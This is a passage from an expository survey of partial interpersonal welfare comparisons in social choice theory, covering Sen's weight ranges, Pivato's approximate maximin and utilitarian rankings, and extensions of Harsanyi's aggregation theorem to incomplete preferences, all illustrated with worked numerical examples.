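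The assumption about what the set contains matters once there are three people. With r = 2, the full set includes the weightings (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) for Ana, Ben and Cara, in that order. A smaller set contains only (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2) and their averages. In both sets the highest ratio is 2 for every pair, so both satisfy strong symmetry and have d = 1/4. But if Ana gains 3.5 while Ben and Cara lose 1 each, the change passes at every weighting in the smaller set and fails in the full set at (1, 2, 2), where the gain counts for 3.5 and the losses for 4.

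For a finite list of states, the uniform bound also determines when the ranking is complete. For each pair in which somebody gains and somebody loses, let s be the ratio of the smaller to the larger of total gain and total loss. The test ranks the pair exactly when s ≤ 1/r, or equivalently d ≥ s², since d = 1/r². The whole list is therefore ordered exactly when d is at least the square of the largest s.

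In the earlier example with three states, Ana had 12, 18 and 8 in x, y and z, and Ben had 12, 4 and 13.

| Pair | Total gain and total loss | s | Degree of comparability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and z | 4 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| x and y | 8 and 6 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| y and z | 10 and 9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

A complete ranking of these states requires d to be at least 0.81, or r to be at most about 1.11, while choosing x over z requires hardly any comparability. How high the index needs to be therefore depends on which states are being compared.

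### When weights depend on strength of feeling

Economists have done little with partial comparability since 1970. Piggins and Salles find only two exceptions in the large literature on interpersonal comparisons, Blackorby and Kaushik Basu. Pivato adds a 1975 contribution by Ben Fine. Fine and Blackorby both connect a person's weight with how strongly the person feels.

Fine (1996), in *Reconciling interpersonal comparability and the intensity of preference for the utility sum rule*, shows that restricting the utilities an observer may assign to people makes the utility sum rule more decisive. Fine interprets this restriction either as a limit on the trade-offs between people, which is Sen's degree of comparability, or as a limit on how intensely each person can prefer one alternative to another, which Fine calls the degree of ordinality.

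Ana's numbers illustrate the difference. She gains 4 in moving from z to x and another 6 in moving from x to y. If the observer is unsure of her weight and lets it range from 1/2 to 2, the first gain counts for anything from 2 to 8 and the second for anything from 3 to 12. If the observer is sure that her weight is 1 but unsure how much she prefers x to z, the first gain may still range from 2 to 8, but the second stays at 6. In both cases x ranks above z, since Ben loses only 1 in moving from z to x. Ben loses 8 in moving from x to y, so x ranks above y if Ana's gain is fixed at 6, but the pair is unranked if her gain can count for anything from 3 to 12.

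Fine finds that an observer can substitute one kind of restriction for the other. Giving more weight to the worse off corresponds to being more averse to satisfying the higher levels of people's preferences, which gives priority to helping people near the bottom of their own orderings. Fine compares this with the measurement of income inequality, where aversion to inequality is equivalent to extra weight for the poor. For example, an observer who adds up the square roots of incomes values a small rise in income twice as much for someone on £10,000 as for someone on £40,000. Another observer could judge small changes the same way by adding up the incomes themselves and giving the poorer person double weight. The degree of comparability therefore does not measure everything a ranking assumes, because some assumptions may be in the welfare numbers.

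Blackorby lets the weights depend on strength of feeling, relative to some norm. This has some appeal in the case where one person loses 1,000 so that a million others can gain 1 each. If each person's weight equals the size of their own gain or loss, the loss counts for 1,000 × 1,000, which exactly balances the million small gains.

But weights that change from pair to pair can destroy transitivity. Suppose the same rule applies to three new states.

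| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's welfare | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben's welfare | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Cara's welfare | 0 | 0 | 4 |

From a to b, Ana's loss of 3 counts for 9 and Ben's gain of 4 counts for 16, so b ranks above a. From b to c, Ana loses another 3 and Cara gains 4, so c ranks above b. But directly from a to c, Ana's loss of 6 counts for 36 and the two gains together count for 32, so a ranks above c, which completes a cycle. Blackorby's procedure yields partial orderings, which cannot contain cycles, so it must restrict the weights more than this simple rule does. Someone who wants large losses to count disproportionately can avoid cycles by transforming each person's welfare in each state before adding, because each state then has its own total.

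### The starting unit

A range such as 1/2 to 2 has no meaning until each person's numbers have a unit. Ana gains 4 in moving from z to x, and Ben loses 1, so x ranks above z when r = 2. If Ben's welfare is expressed in a unit one fifth the size, his loss becomes 5. Neither the gain nor the loss is then twice the other, and the pair is unranked. If the unit is one twentieth of the original, his loss is 20, and z ranks above x. The ranking has reversed even though Ana and Ben fare exactly as they did before and the observer still uses "a factor of two".

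An observer who knows about the change of unit can correct for it. When Ben's numbers become five times as large, Ana's relative weight must also increase fivefold, so the range from 1/2 to 2 becomes 2.5 to 10. Ana's gain of 4 counts for between 10 and 40, against Ben's loss of 5. On the original scale it counted for between 2 and 8, against a loss of 1. In either unit, Ana's gain matters between two and eight times as much as Ben's loss. This is the observer's actual judgement, a comparison of changes in two people's lives that doesn't depend on the unit.

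Sen's index d does not show a mistake here, because it measures only the width of a range and not its position. The ranges from 1/2 to 2, from 2.5 to 10 and from 1/40 to 1/10 all have d = 1/4. It is an advantage that d doesn't depend on the unit, but two observers with the same d can reach opposite rankings. On the original numbers, an observer with the range from 1/2 to 2 ranks x above z, and one with the range from 1/40 to 1/10 ranks z above x. A wide range is therefore not necessarily a modest assumption, since somebody must still decide where to centre it.

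One reply is to fix the unit by a rule, as relative utilitarianism does by counting the distance between each person's worst and best states as 1. A bound of 2 then has a definite meaning, namely that Ana's whole distance counts for at least half and at most twice as much as Ben's. But even with the bound, the ranking of two states can depend on which other states are included. With r = 2, x ranks above z, because Ana's rescaled gain is 0.4 and Ben's rescaled loss is about 0.11. Adding a state in which Ana has −82 shrinks her rescaled gain to 0.04, and z then ranks above x. An observer could prevent this by fixing the worst and best states in advance, but would then have to say why they are equally far apart for everyone.

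In 1881, Francis Edgeworth suggested instead using the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit. This unit does not depend on which other states are available, but it gives more influence to people who make finer distinctions. An observer may doubt that someone who can tell twenty grades of comfort apart has twice as much at stake as someone who can tell ten. A bound of 2 on the value of a noticeable step would allow for some of that doubt.

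Another reply treats welfare as a quantity that exists independently of the numbers, and the range as the possible error in measuring it. A surveyor might similarly know that two old measuring rods differ in length by at most a factor of two. Relabelling one of the rods changes the figures and the conversion between them, but not the distances. On this view there is a fact about how Ana's gain compares with Ben's loss, and the range is right if it includes the weights that match that fact.

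Sen's ranges of welfare weights give partial comparability a clear meaning, but they require an assumption that many economists would reject. If utility numbers only represent each person's own preferences, nothing links one person's unit to another's, and the claim that Ana's unit is worth between half and twice Ben's is neither right nor wrong. The weights therefore require either a quantity of welfare that the numbers at least roughly measure, or an ethical judgement about whose gains matter more. Robbins would have accepted the ethical judgement, as long as nobody presented it as a measurement.

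## Rough comparisons without numerical welfare scales

An observer can also compare people roughly without first giving anyone a welfare number. Pivato starts by ranking a person's possible conditions, and leaves many pairs of conditions unranked. Each condition is written (ψ, s), where ψ is the person's psychological state, including beliefs, desires, memories and temperament, and s is their physical state, including health, wealth and surroundings. Most models in social choice fix each person's psychology and vary only the circumstances, but Pivato lets both vary, so comparing Ana with Ben means comparing her (ψ, s) with his. The ranking may concern happiness, preferences or capabilities, depending on the observer's view of welfare.

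The ranking is a quasi-ordering that meets two requirements. If two conditions share a psychology, the ranking must order them as someone with that psychology would order the two physical states, so an observer cannot overrule Ana about which circumstances suit her better. And for any condition Ana is in, there must be a physical state in which Ben's condition ranks at least as high as hers and another in which it ranks no higher. These states may be as extreme as perfect comfort and torture, so the ranking can still leave a very wide range of Ben's conditions uncompared with Ana's.

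### Past selves, future selves and strangers

Pivato argues that people already make rough welfare comparisons without numerical scales. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his family are suffering in a concentration camp, Zara is better off on any usual account of welfare. If their circumstances are about equal, it is hard to say who is better off.

People also compare themselves with their past and future selves. A woman who remembers enjoying the piano less as a teenager is comparing two psychologies, because the teenager had different tastes and beliefs. Someone who saves money expects their older self to get more out of it than their present self would. Education, therapy and addictive drugs change the person who chooses them, so choosing well requires comparing possible future selves. If a patient would refuse a treatment now but be glad of it afterwards, Pivato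 would follow neither set of preferences and would ask directly whether the patient is better off before or after the treatment.

The argument from planning is the weakest of these. Choosing a future shows that people have preferences about who they become, not that they judge correctly how well off each self would be. Memory is better evidence because the person has been in both conditions, but it covers only minds connected to the person's own. The clear cases support comparisons between strangers, but only when their circumstances differ enormously. This is enough for a ranking that occasionally compares strangers, which is all the model requires.

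### From conditions to social states

The most cautious way to rank social states is to match people one to one. State x ranks at least as high as y if an observer can pair each person in x with a different person in y who is no better off. This is the Suppes–Sen ranking, named after the philosopher Patrick Suppes and Sen. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2009) illustrates it with a spare concert ticket. Isolde loves Chopin and has complained for months about missing the concert, while Jack would go only to avoid a dull evening at home. They are otherwise about equally well off. Isolde with the ticket is at least as well off as Jack with it, and Jack without it is at least as well off as Isolde without it, so giving it to Isolde ranks higher.

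One-to-one matching leaves many obvious improvements unranked. Suppose a wealthy 51 per cent of the population give up a little so that a destitute 49 per cent can gain a great deal. If the richest person gives up anything, nobody in the new state is as well off as that person was in the old one, so the matching fails.

Approximate maximin drops the one-to-one requirement. State x ranks at least as high as state y if, for every person in x, somebody in y is no better off. The same badly off person in y can be matched with several people in x. If everyone can be compared with everyone else, this is ordinary maximin.

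Suppose the welfare levels of Ana, Ben and Cara are only partly comparable. In one of Pivato's examples, a person ranks above somebody else only if the gap between their numbers exceeds a margin, which is larger for people who are psychologically less alike. Let the margin be 2 between Ana and Ben, 3 between Ben and Cara, and 5 between Ana and Cara. (The last margin cannot exceed 5, the sum of the other two, or the ranking would not be transitive.)

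| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Ben | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Cara | 13 | 10 | 11 |

The Pareto ranking and one-to-one matching leave all three pairs unranked. Approximate maximin ranks y above x, because everyone in y is better off than Ana is in x. Ana has 4 in x. In y, Ana and Ben each have 4 more than that and Cara has 6 more, which exceeds the margin wherever one applies. Approximate maximin also ranks y above z, because everyone in y is better off than Ben is in z. It does not rank x and z, because Ben's 5 in z is only 1 more than Ana's 4 in x, so either could be worse off. Exact comparisons of levels would rank z above x.

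In this example only the zero of each person's scale is uncertain, so gains are fully comparable. The sums are 27, 26 and 25, which puts x first. An observer can therefore know which state has the highest total without knowing in which state the worst-off person fares worst.

Approximate maximin needs only judgements about who is no better off than whom, not numerical welfare levels. Pivato shows that, under mild assumptions, it is also an intersection ranking like Sen's, with maximin in place of weighted sums. A "hedometer" is a hypothetical instrument that measures everyone's well-being on one scale, and many possible hedometers are consistent with the observer's partial ranking of conditions. State x ranks at least as high as y exactly when, on every such hedometer, the lowest reading in x is at least as high as the lowest reading in y.

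An observer could combine the hedometers with some other rule, but a theorem in the same paper limits the choice. It assumes that the combined ranking must rank two states whenever everyone in both can be compared with everyone else. Sums don't meet this condition, because ranking people's levels does not fix the size of the gaps between them. The rule must instead give priority to one position, such as the worst off or the third worst off. If the combined ranking must also favour narrowing the gap between two people in at least one case, approximate maximin includes all of that ranking's "at least as high" judgements. Pivato (2013), in *Social welfare with incomplete ordinal interpersonal comparisons*, derives versions of maximin and leximin from axioms. Leximin compares the second worst off when the worst off are tied.

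The approximate utilitarian ranking requires an observer to rank lotteries over conditions as well as the conditions themselves. To compare two social states, the observer imagines having an equal chance of being each person in a state, with that person's psychology and circumstances, and then ranks the two resulting lotteries. Pivato proves that this ranking consists of the comparisons shared by all rankings that respect the Pareto principle, treat people alike and satisfy a standard linearity axiom for lotteries. If everyone's psychology stays fixed, the approximate utilitarian ranking reduces to Sen's ranking by a set of weights.

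### How much of the Pareto frontier is left

The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible states in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The Pareto ranking gives no basis for choosing between these states, but Pivato finds that even very weak interpersonal comparisons can narrow the choice to a relatively small part of the frontier.

Suppose that Ana can have welfare a and Ben welfare b as long as a² + b² is at most 100. The frontier is then a quarter circle from (10, 0) to (0, 10). If their welfare levels are comparable to within a margin of 2, then for each frontier point where they differ by more than 2, approximate maximin ranks some other feasible state higher. This leaves the points from (8, 6) to (6, 8), about 18 per cent of the frontier. If instead Ana's weight relative to Ben's lies between 1/2 and 2, the approximate utilitarian ranking leaves the points from about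 (8.9, 4.5) to (4.5, 8.9), about 41 per cent of the frontier.

The result depends on the shape of the frontier. If Ana and Ben can trade welfare one for one, so that the frontier is the straight line a + b = 10, weights from 1/2 to 2 exclude none of it, while the margin of 2 still excludes four fifths. Ranges of weights narrow the choice most when each additional unit of welfare for one person requires a larger loss for the other.

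### Ranking changes in welfare

An observer who cannot say whether Ana or Ben is better off may still be able to say which of them would gain more from a change. Pivato therefore also develops a model that ranks changes from one condition to another. The ranking can be incomplete, but it must be consistent in four ways:

- Staying in the same condition counts the same for everyone.
- If one gain is at least as large as another, reversing it is at least as large a loss.
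- If each of two successive gains is at least as large as its counterpart in another sequence, so is the combined gain.
- The order in which the gains occur makes no difference to this.

A social difference preorder applies the same requirements to changes that affect a whole population. It must also respect the Pareto principle and treat everyone alike. The main examples are the quasi-utilitarian preorders. Each uses a set of utility functions that fit the observer's comparisons, and ranks one social change at least as high as another if the first has at least as large a total gain under every function in the set. The approximate utilitarian preorder uses all the functions that fit.

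Pivato proves that, in a finite population, agreement among a set of social welfare functions can represent a social difference preorder only if the preorder is quasi-utilitarian. This excludes maximin, because equal gains must count equally whether they go to the worst-off person or to someone else. An observer who wants to give priority to the worse off must build that priority into the comparisons of individual gains.

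An observer can sometimes add up gains and losses without numbers. In Roberts's three-person example, moving from y to x gains Ana more than Ben loses, and Ben loses more than Cara does. This doesn't settle whether Ana's gain exceeds the two losses together. But suppose there is a state z that is better for Ben than y by exactly the amount that Cara loses. Ben's loss from z to x then equals his loss from y to x plus Cara's, and the observer can compare it directly with Ana's gain. Roberts proves that if a rule cannot use third states in this way, Arrow's other conditions force it to give two people equal weight and everyone else none.

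Pivato's "net gain" ranking works on the same principle, combining many people's gains into one large change and comparing that with another. It requires no utility functions. Every social difference preorder includes the net gain ranking's comparisons. These are the only comparisons that all such preorders share if the observer's ranking of changes is "empathic", meaning that for any change one person could undergo, anyone else could undergo an exactly equivalent one. If, in addition, the population is finite and a set of utility functions represents the observer's comparisons, the net gain and approximate utilitarian rankings coincide.

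Pivato calls the empathy requirement somewhat restrictive, and it fails in the simplest version of Sen's model. If Ana's weight relative to Ben's can be anything from 1/2 to 2, a gain of 4 for Ana is worth as much as a gain of between 2 and 8 for Ben, depending on the weight, so no single change in Ben's welfare matches it for all weights.

The following example does not depend on empathy. Juan has $128 and Sue has $2,047. A tax takes $1,023 from Sue, but $638 is wasted and Juan receives only $385. Pivato assumes that each doubling of wealth brings a person the same benefit, and that the observer can compare Juan's benefits with Sue's to within a factor of 2. Juan's wealth slightly more than quadruples, which is just over two doublings, while Sue loses just under half of hers, which reverses just under one doubling. His gain is therefore more than twice her loss, and every social difference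 preorder ranks the transfer at least as high as doing nothing. The assumption about doublings matters more here than the factor of 2, because doing nothing would rank higher if a dollar were worth the same at every level of wealth.

### Where the comparisons could come from

An obvious way to rank conditions is to score them on several criteria, such as health and education, and rank one above another if it scores higher on all of them. Pivato explains why this fails, using a result of Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu. Suppose Ana prefers the scores (2, 1) to (1, 2), and Ben prefers (1, 2) to (2, 1). Small improvements do not change their minds, so Ana still prefers (2, 1) to (1.01, 2.01), and Ben still prefers (1, 2) to (2.01, 1.01). The following comparisons then form a cycle:

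- Ana at (2, 1) is better off than Ana at (1.01, 2.01), by her own preference.
- Ana at (1.01, 2.01) is better off than Ben at (1, 2), because both scores are higher.
- Ben at (1, 2) is better off than Ben at (2.01, 1.01), by his own preference.
- Ben at (2.01, 1.01) is better off than Ana at (2, 1), because both scores are higher.

Although the method requires agreement on every criterion, it treats any two people with the same scores as equally well off, which leaves almost no room for differences in their preferences. When scores and preferences conflict, an observer has to give up one or the other. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012) make respect for individual preferences their key value and derive an incomplete ranking of personal situations from ordinal preferences alone.

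A different approach relies on envy and pity. Each person compares their own condition with others', and the observer accepts a comparison between two people only if both agree with it. This can also fail. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that he is better off with 8 units of some good than she is with 9. Ben and Cara agree that she is better off with 7 than he is with 8, and Cara and Ana agree that Ana is better off with 6 than Cara is with 7. Together, these comparisons imply that Ana is better off with 6 than with 9, although she prefers 9. Pivato shows that the method works if third parties respect what two people agree on. For example, if Ana and Ben agree that Ben is better off, anyone who envies Ana must also envy Ben.

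The remaining approach joins local comparisons, an idea that Ignacio Ortuño-Ortin and John Roemer proposed in 1991. Each person judges only people with similar psychologies, perhaps including their own past and future selves, and any two people must agree on the comparisons they can both make. Chains of these judgements then connect very different people. A chain that loops back to its starting point can produce the same contradiction as envy and pity. Pivato prevents this by imposing a consistency requirement and assuming that the space of psychologies has no holes, so that any loop can shrink to a point in small steps. Each step replaces two local judgements with one that a single person can make, so any contradiction would eventually appear within one person's own judgements, which are consistent. Nobody knows whether human psychology has this structure. Pivato offers these constructions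 to show that rough comparisons can be well defined in principle, not as practical methods.

### Meaningless or merely unavailable

Gaps in such a ranking may mean that the observer knows only part of a true and complete ranking, or that there is no fact about which of two unranked conditions is better. Pivato's model allows both readings. Roberts makes a similar distinction for social choice in general, between meaningless comparisons and those that are meaningful but unavailable. A social ranking must not depend on a meaningless comparison. If a comparison is only unavailable, the observer can either rank two states only when the available information is enough to do so, as Sen does, or estimate what is missing.

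Roberts suggests expressing partial comparability as a probability distribution over utility functions. An observer could then rank states by the expected sum of welfare, which gives a complete ranking, or rank two states only when one of them very probably has the higher sum. Roberts sees merit in the second option, but with three equally likely weightings, a threshold of two thirds can produce the same cycle as majority voting among three voters. Pivato requires unanimity for the same reason when a jury compares people's well-being.

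Ranking policies by expected weighted sums avoids cycles but requires a common unit. Suppose Ana's weight is equally likely to be half or twice Ben's, and a policy gives Ana 1 and takes 1.1 from Ben. If Ben's weight is fixed at 1, Ana's weight averages 1.25, so her gain outweighs his loss. If Ana's weight is fixed at 1, Ben's averages 1.25, so his loss counts for 1.375 and outweighs her gain. Pivato avoids this problem by assuming that a true hedometer, or measure of well-being, exists and that only its readings are uncertain. With further axioms, he derives that a planner should maximize the expected total reading. But if comparisons between Ana's and Ben's units are meaningless, there is no true hedometer to estimate, and assigning probabilities to the weights cannot supply the missing comparisons. *Risky social choice with incomplete or noisy interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato,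 2013) considers both incomplete and noisy comparisons when outcomes are uncertain.

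## Aggregation under risk when preferences are incomplete

Sen started from weighted sums and asked which weights to admit. The economist John Harsanyi had already derived a weighted sum in 1955 from assumptions about risk. In this theory, a lottery gives each possible outcome a known probability. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
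- The social ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the social ranking puts it at least as high. This is the Pareto condition.

The axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third does not change which of them is better. Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Together, they let us give each outcome a utility so that better lotteries have higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. If Ana is indifferent between getting an outcome for sure and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of her best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of her worst, the sure outcome has a utility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 for her worst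 to 1 for her best.

Under these premises, the social ranking has the utility function

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where uᵢ is person i's utility function, no weight θᵢ is negative, and the constant γ does not affect the ranking.

### Why the sum appears

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for the two-person case that requires little mathematics. Suppose Ana's and Ben's utilities each run from 0 to 1, and V(a, b) is the social utility of a state in which Ana has utility a and Ben has utility b, with V(0, 0) = 0 and V(1, 1) = 1.

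Now compare two coin tosses. In the matched toss, heads gives Ana a and Ben b, and tails gives both of them 0. In the split toss, heads gives Ana a and Ben 0, and tails gives Ana 0 and Ben b. Either way, Ana has an even chance of a or 0, and Ben has an even chance of b or 0. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so by the Pareto condition the tosses tie, which means that

V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

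While Ben stays at 0, the social ranking must follow Ana's preferences. She is indifferent between having a for certain and having a chance a of 1, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Ben. If we write θ for V(1, 0), then V(0, 1) must be 1 − θ, and

V(a, b) = θa + (1 − θ)b.

The tie between the two tosses is the most questionable step. If a and b are both 1, the matched toss always leaves Ana and Ben equal, while the split toss puts one at the top and the other at the bottom. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries.

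### A range of weights from the same axioms

The weight θ is also a probability. The state in which Ana is at her best and Ben at his worst is exactly as good as a lottery that puts both at their best with probability θ and both at their worst otherwise. Completeness guarantees that such a probability exists, but an observer may be unable to name it. Suppose the observer is sure only that the state is at least as good as the lottery with probability 1/3 and no better than the lottery with probability 2/3. Then θ can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3, and Ana's weight relative to Ben's, θ/(1 − θ), ranges from 1/2 to 2.

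Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) prove the general result in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*. Suppose everyone's preferences are complete, and the social ranking satisfies all the axioms except completeness. Then the Pareto condition holds exactly when the social ranking consists of the comparisons on which all weightings in some convex set agree. This is Sen's intersection ranking, derived here from axioms about risk.

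The theorem supports the form of Sen's ranking but does not help anyone choose the admissible set. A single weighting satisfies the axioms, and so does the set of all non-negative weightings. The observer still has to say which chances of a good outcome for both would be better than favouring Ana and which would be worse.

### Sets of utility functions

A person may also be unable to rank two lotteries, or may have complete preferences that a planner has only partly identified. In either case, a set of utility functions can replace a single one. One lottery is then at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Shapley and Baucells (1998) and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed that preferences have such a representation if they satisfy the usual axioms other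 than completeness.

Danan and colleagues extend Harsanyi's theorem to this case in two parts. The weaker version of the Pareto condition, Pareto indifference, requires a social tie whenever everyone is indifferent. It holds exactly when every social utility function has the form

u₀ = Σ (αᵢuᵢ − βᵢvᵢ) + γ,

where uᵢ and vᵢ both come from person i's set, and αᵢ and βᵢ are zero or more. Under the full Pareto condition, and with a technical assumption, the negative terms disappear and each social utility function is again a sum Σ θᵢuᵢ + γ.

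An example with four outcomes shows why one weight per person is not always enough under Pareto indifference. Ana has a single utility function, while Ben has two and all their mixtures.

| Outcome | Ana, u₁ | Ben, u₂ᵃ | Ben, u₂ᵇ | Society, u₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ben is sure that z is better than y and w, but he cannot place x, which may be as good as z or worse than everything else. Ana and Ben are both indifferent between two lotteries only if the lotteries are identical, so Pareto indifference does not restrict the social ranking. Society's utility function here is u₁ + 2u₂ᵃ − u₂ᵇ, which equals 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 at x.

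Suppose u₀ is a constant plus a weighted sum of utilities, with one weight for each person. All the functions are 0 at w, so the constant must be 0. At y only Ana's utility differs from 0, which fixes her weight at 1. At z only Ben's utility differs from 0, and it is 1 on all his functions, so his weight is also 1. The sum at x is then at most 2, but u₀ is 4 there.

The negative term means that society can rank lotteries against Ben's preferences even when Ana is indifferent. For example, Ana is indifferent between an even chance of y or z and an even chance of x or w. For Ben, the first lottery is at least as good on all his utility functions and better on u₂ᵇ. But society's expected utility is 1 for the first lottery and 2 for the second. The full Pareto condition rules out this ranking.

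The proof applies the cones of accepted differences to changes from one lottery to another. Each person accepts a cone of changes, and the Pareto condition requires every change in the intersection of these cones to be socially accepted. The utility functions that assign a nonnegative value to every change in the intersection are sums of multiples of functions from the individual sets, or limits of such sums. For Pareto indifference, the argument uses only the changes that leave each person indifferent. A function that assigns zero to all of one person's indifferent changes can be a difference between two of that person's utility functions, which explains the negative terms.

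The technical assumption ensures that the limits are also sums. It poses no problem if finitely many utility functions represent each person's preferences. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, drop continuity and allow infinitely many people, with utilities that may be vectors instead of single numbers.

### Society's gaps and its members' gaps

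A social ranking can be more complete than the individual preferences it is based on. If Ana and Ben each have a set of utility functions, a planner may pick one function from each set, fix the weights and obtain a complete ranking. The social ranking can also be less complete, since people with complete preferences may still disagree.

In both of these cases, the planner can list the admissible weights separately from the admissible utility functions, but this is not always possible. Suppose society's set consists of ¾u₁ + ¼u₂ᵃ, ¼u₁ + ¾u₂ᵇ and their mixtures. Ben's weight is then 1/4 if his true utility function is u₂ᵃ and 3/4 if it is u₂ᵇ. Combining every weight with every function would also admit ¾u₁ + ¼u₂ᵇ, which is not in the set. A planner might weight Ben's utility this way if Ben would dislike x only because of an illness that made everything matter more to him.

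The Pareto condition leaves a planner free to pick among people's utility functions, so even if everyone has the same set of functions, the planner can keep just one and rank options that nobody can compare. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, prevent this with a condition they call Pareto*. If nobody finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, the social ranking must not put p at least as high as q. They assume that at least one outcome is better than another according to every utility function in everyone's set. Pareto* then holds exactly when, for every way of taking one function from each person's set, some social utility function is a weighted sum of the functions taken. If everyone has the same set and both Pareto and Pareto* hold, society must have that set too.

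Pareto* concerns what people want and does not help to choose welfare weights. If everyone's preferences are complete, each person has only one utility function, so any non-empty set of weightings that satisfies the Pareto condition also satisfies Pareto*. Pareto* is most persuasive when people's sets of utility functions reflect a planner's ignorance, because a planner who does not know which functions are correct has no grounds for discarding any that fit everyone.

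A stronger and seemingly natural extension of the Pareto condition fails. It ranks one option above another when all but one person prefer it and the remaining person cannot compare the two. Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, proves that this can produce a cycle in a group of any size above one. With two people, suppose Ana ranks a above b above c and cannot compare d with the others, while Ben ranks c above d above a and cannot compare b with the others. The extension then ranks a above b, b above c, c above d, and d above a. Pareto* avoids this problem because it only prevents rankings and never requires one.

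All these results also assume that people agree about probabilities. If they don't, two people may support the same policy for incompatible reasons. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, a companion paper by Kurata and Nakamura (2025), studies people who have sets of beliefs instead of exact probabilities. If their tastes are diverse enough, the Pareto condition lets society hold only beliefs that everyone with a positive weight considers possible. Two people whose sets of beliefs do not overlap therefore cannot both have a positive weight.

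### Agreement within coalitions

A social ranking may be incomplete because of particular groups of people. In *Multiperson utility*, Baucells and Shapley (2008) give every coalition of one or more people its own ranking of lotteries. Each individual's ranking is complete, but a larger coalition's may not be. Their Extended Pareto Rule requires that if two coalitions with no members in common both prefer x to y, the combined coalition does too.

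If a pair of people has a complete ranking, they have in effect agreed on an exchange rate between their units of utility. The Extended Pareto Rule makes these rates consistent, so they multiply along a chain of people just as bounds on weights do. Baucells and Shapley call this property "no arbitrage". Under a mild assumption about the diversity of preferences, the whole group has a complete ranking once the pairs with complete rankings connect everyone. In a group of twenty, 19 of the 190 pairs can be enough.

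Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, extend this to larger coalitions. In their example with seven people, numbered 1 to 7, the coalitions {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 5, 6} and {4, 7} have complete rankings. Because these coalitions overlap in a connected way, the group of all seven also has a complete ranking. The result requires that for each person there are two lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not.

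Without that requirement, the result can fail. In a counterexample with four people, the coalitions {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4} have complete rankings but the whole group does not. Because the four utility functions are not independent, different weightings can produce the same group utility function, so a coalition's ranking no longer determines its members' relative weights in the larger group.

Exact rates for comparing welfare within a few well-chosen pairs of people can replace a single judgement about everyone. But a couple may agree on every trade-off because one of them usually gets their way, and their rate would then reflect bargaining power as well as welfare.

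### Partial utilitarianism

Harsanyi's theorem takes one set of individual preferences as given, so the weights could be entirely different if someone's preferences changed. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) considers rules that produce a social ranking for every possible combination of utility functions. If such a rule also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must use the same weights for every combination.

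Danan shows that this result no longer holds when individual preferences are incomplete. If the social ranking must satisfy completeness and the independence axiom for lotteries, the only possible rule ties everything. Suppose Ana gains between 1 and 3 in moving from y to x, depending on her utility function, and Ben gains between 2 and 4. If these ranges were widened to run from −3 to 3 and from −4 to 4, the move from x to y would have the same ranges as the move from y to x, so the rule could not favour either state and completeness would force a tie. The independence axiom implies that a comparison valid for the wider ranges is also valid for narrower ranges inside them. The rule must therefore tie x with y in the original case, although both people certainly gain from moving to x.

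When Danan's partial utilitarianism allows the social ranking to be incomplete, it uses a unique set of weightings. Then x ranks at least as high as y only if its weighted sum of utilities is at least as high under every weighting and every combination of people's utility functions. It is enough to check the utility function least favourable to x for each person. Suppose that moving from y to x gives Ana a gain of between 4 and 8 and Ben a loss of between 1 and 3, and that Ana's weight relative to Ben's ranges from 1/2 to 2. With the middle values of 6 and 2, x would rank above y, because half of 6 exceeds 2. With the full ranges it does not, because half of 4 is less than 3. Doubts about people's preferences and about their weights can together prevent a ranking when neither would alone.

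A complete social ranking cannot satisfy the independence axiom here. Danan's complete version scores each option by its lowest weighted average over the admissible set. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben have 12 and 12 in x, 18 and 4 in y, and 8 and 13 in z. If Ana's share of the total weight runs from 1/3 to 2/3, the scores are 12 for x, about 8.7 for y and about 9.7 for z. A coin toss between y and z scores 10, more than either y or z for certain, which violates the independence axiom.

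Like maximin, these scores require comparable levels of welfare. Adding 100 to all of Ben's figures leaves every gain and loss unchanged but moves y from last place to first. Danan suggests using the incomplete ranking wherever it ranks two options and the lowest weighted average elsewhere. This fallback therefore needs information that unit comparability does not provide.

### Does lottery utility measure welfare?

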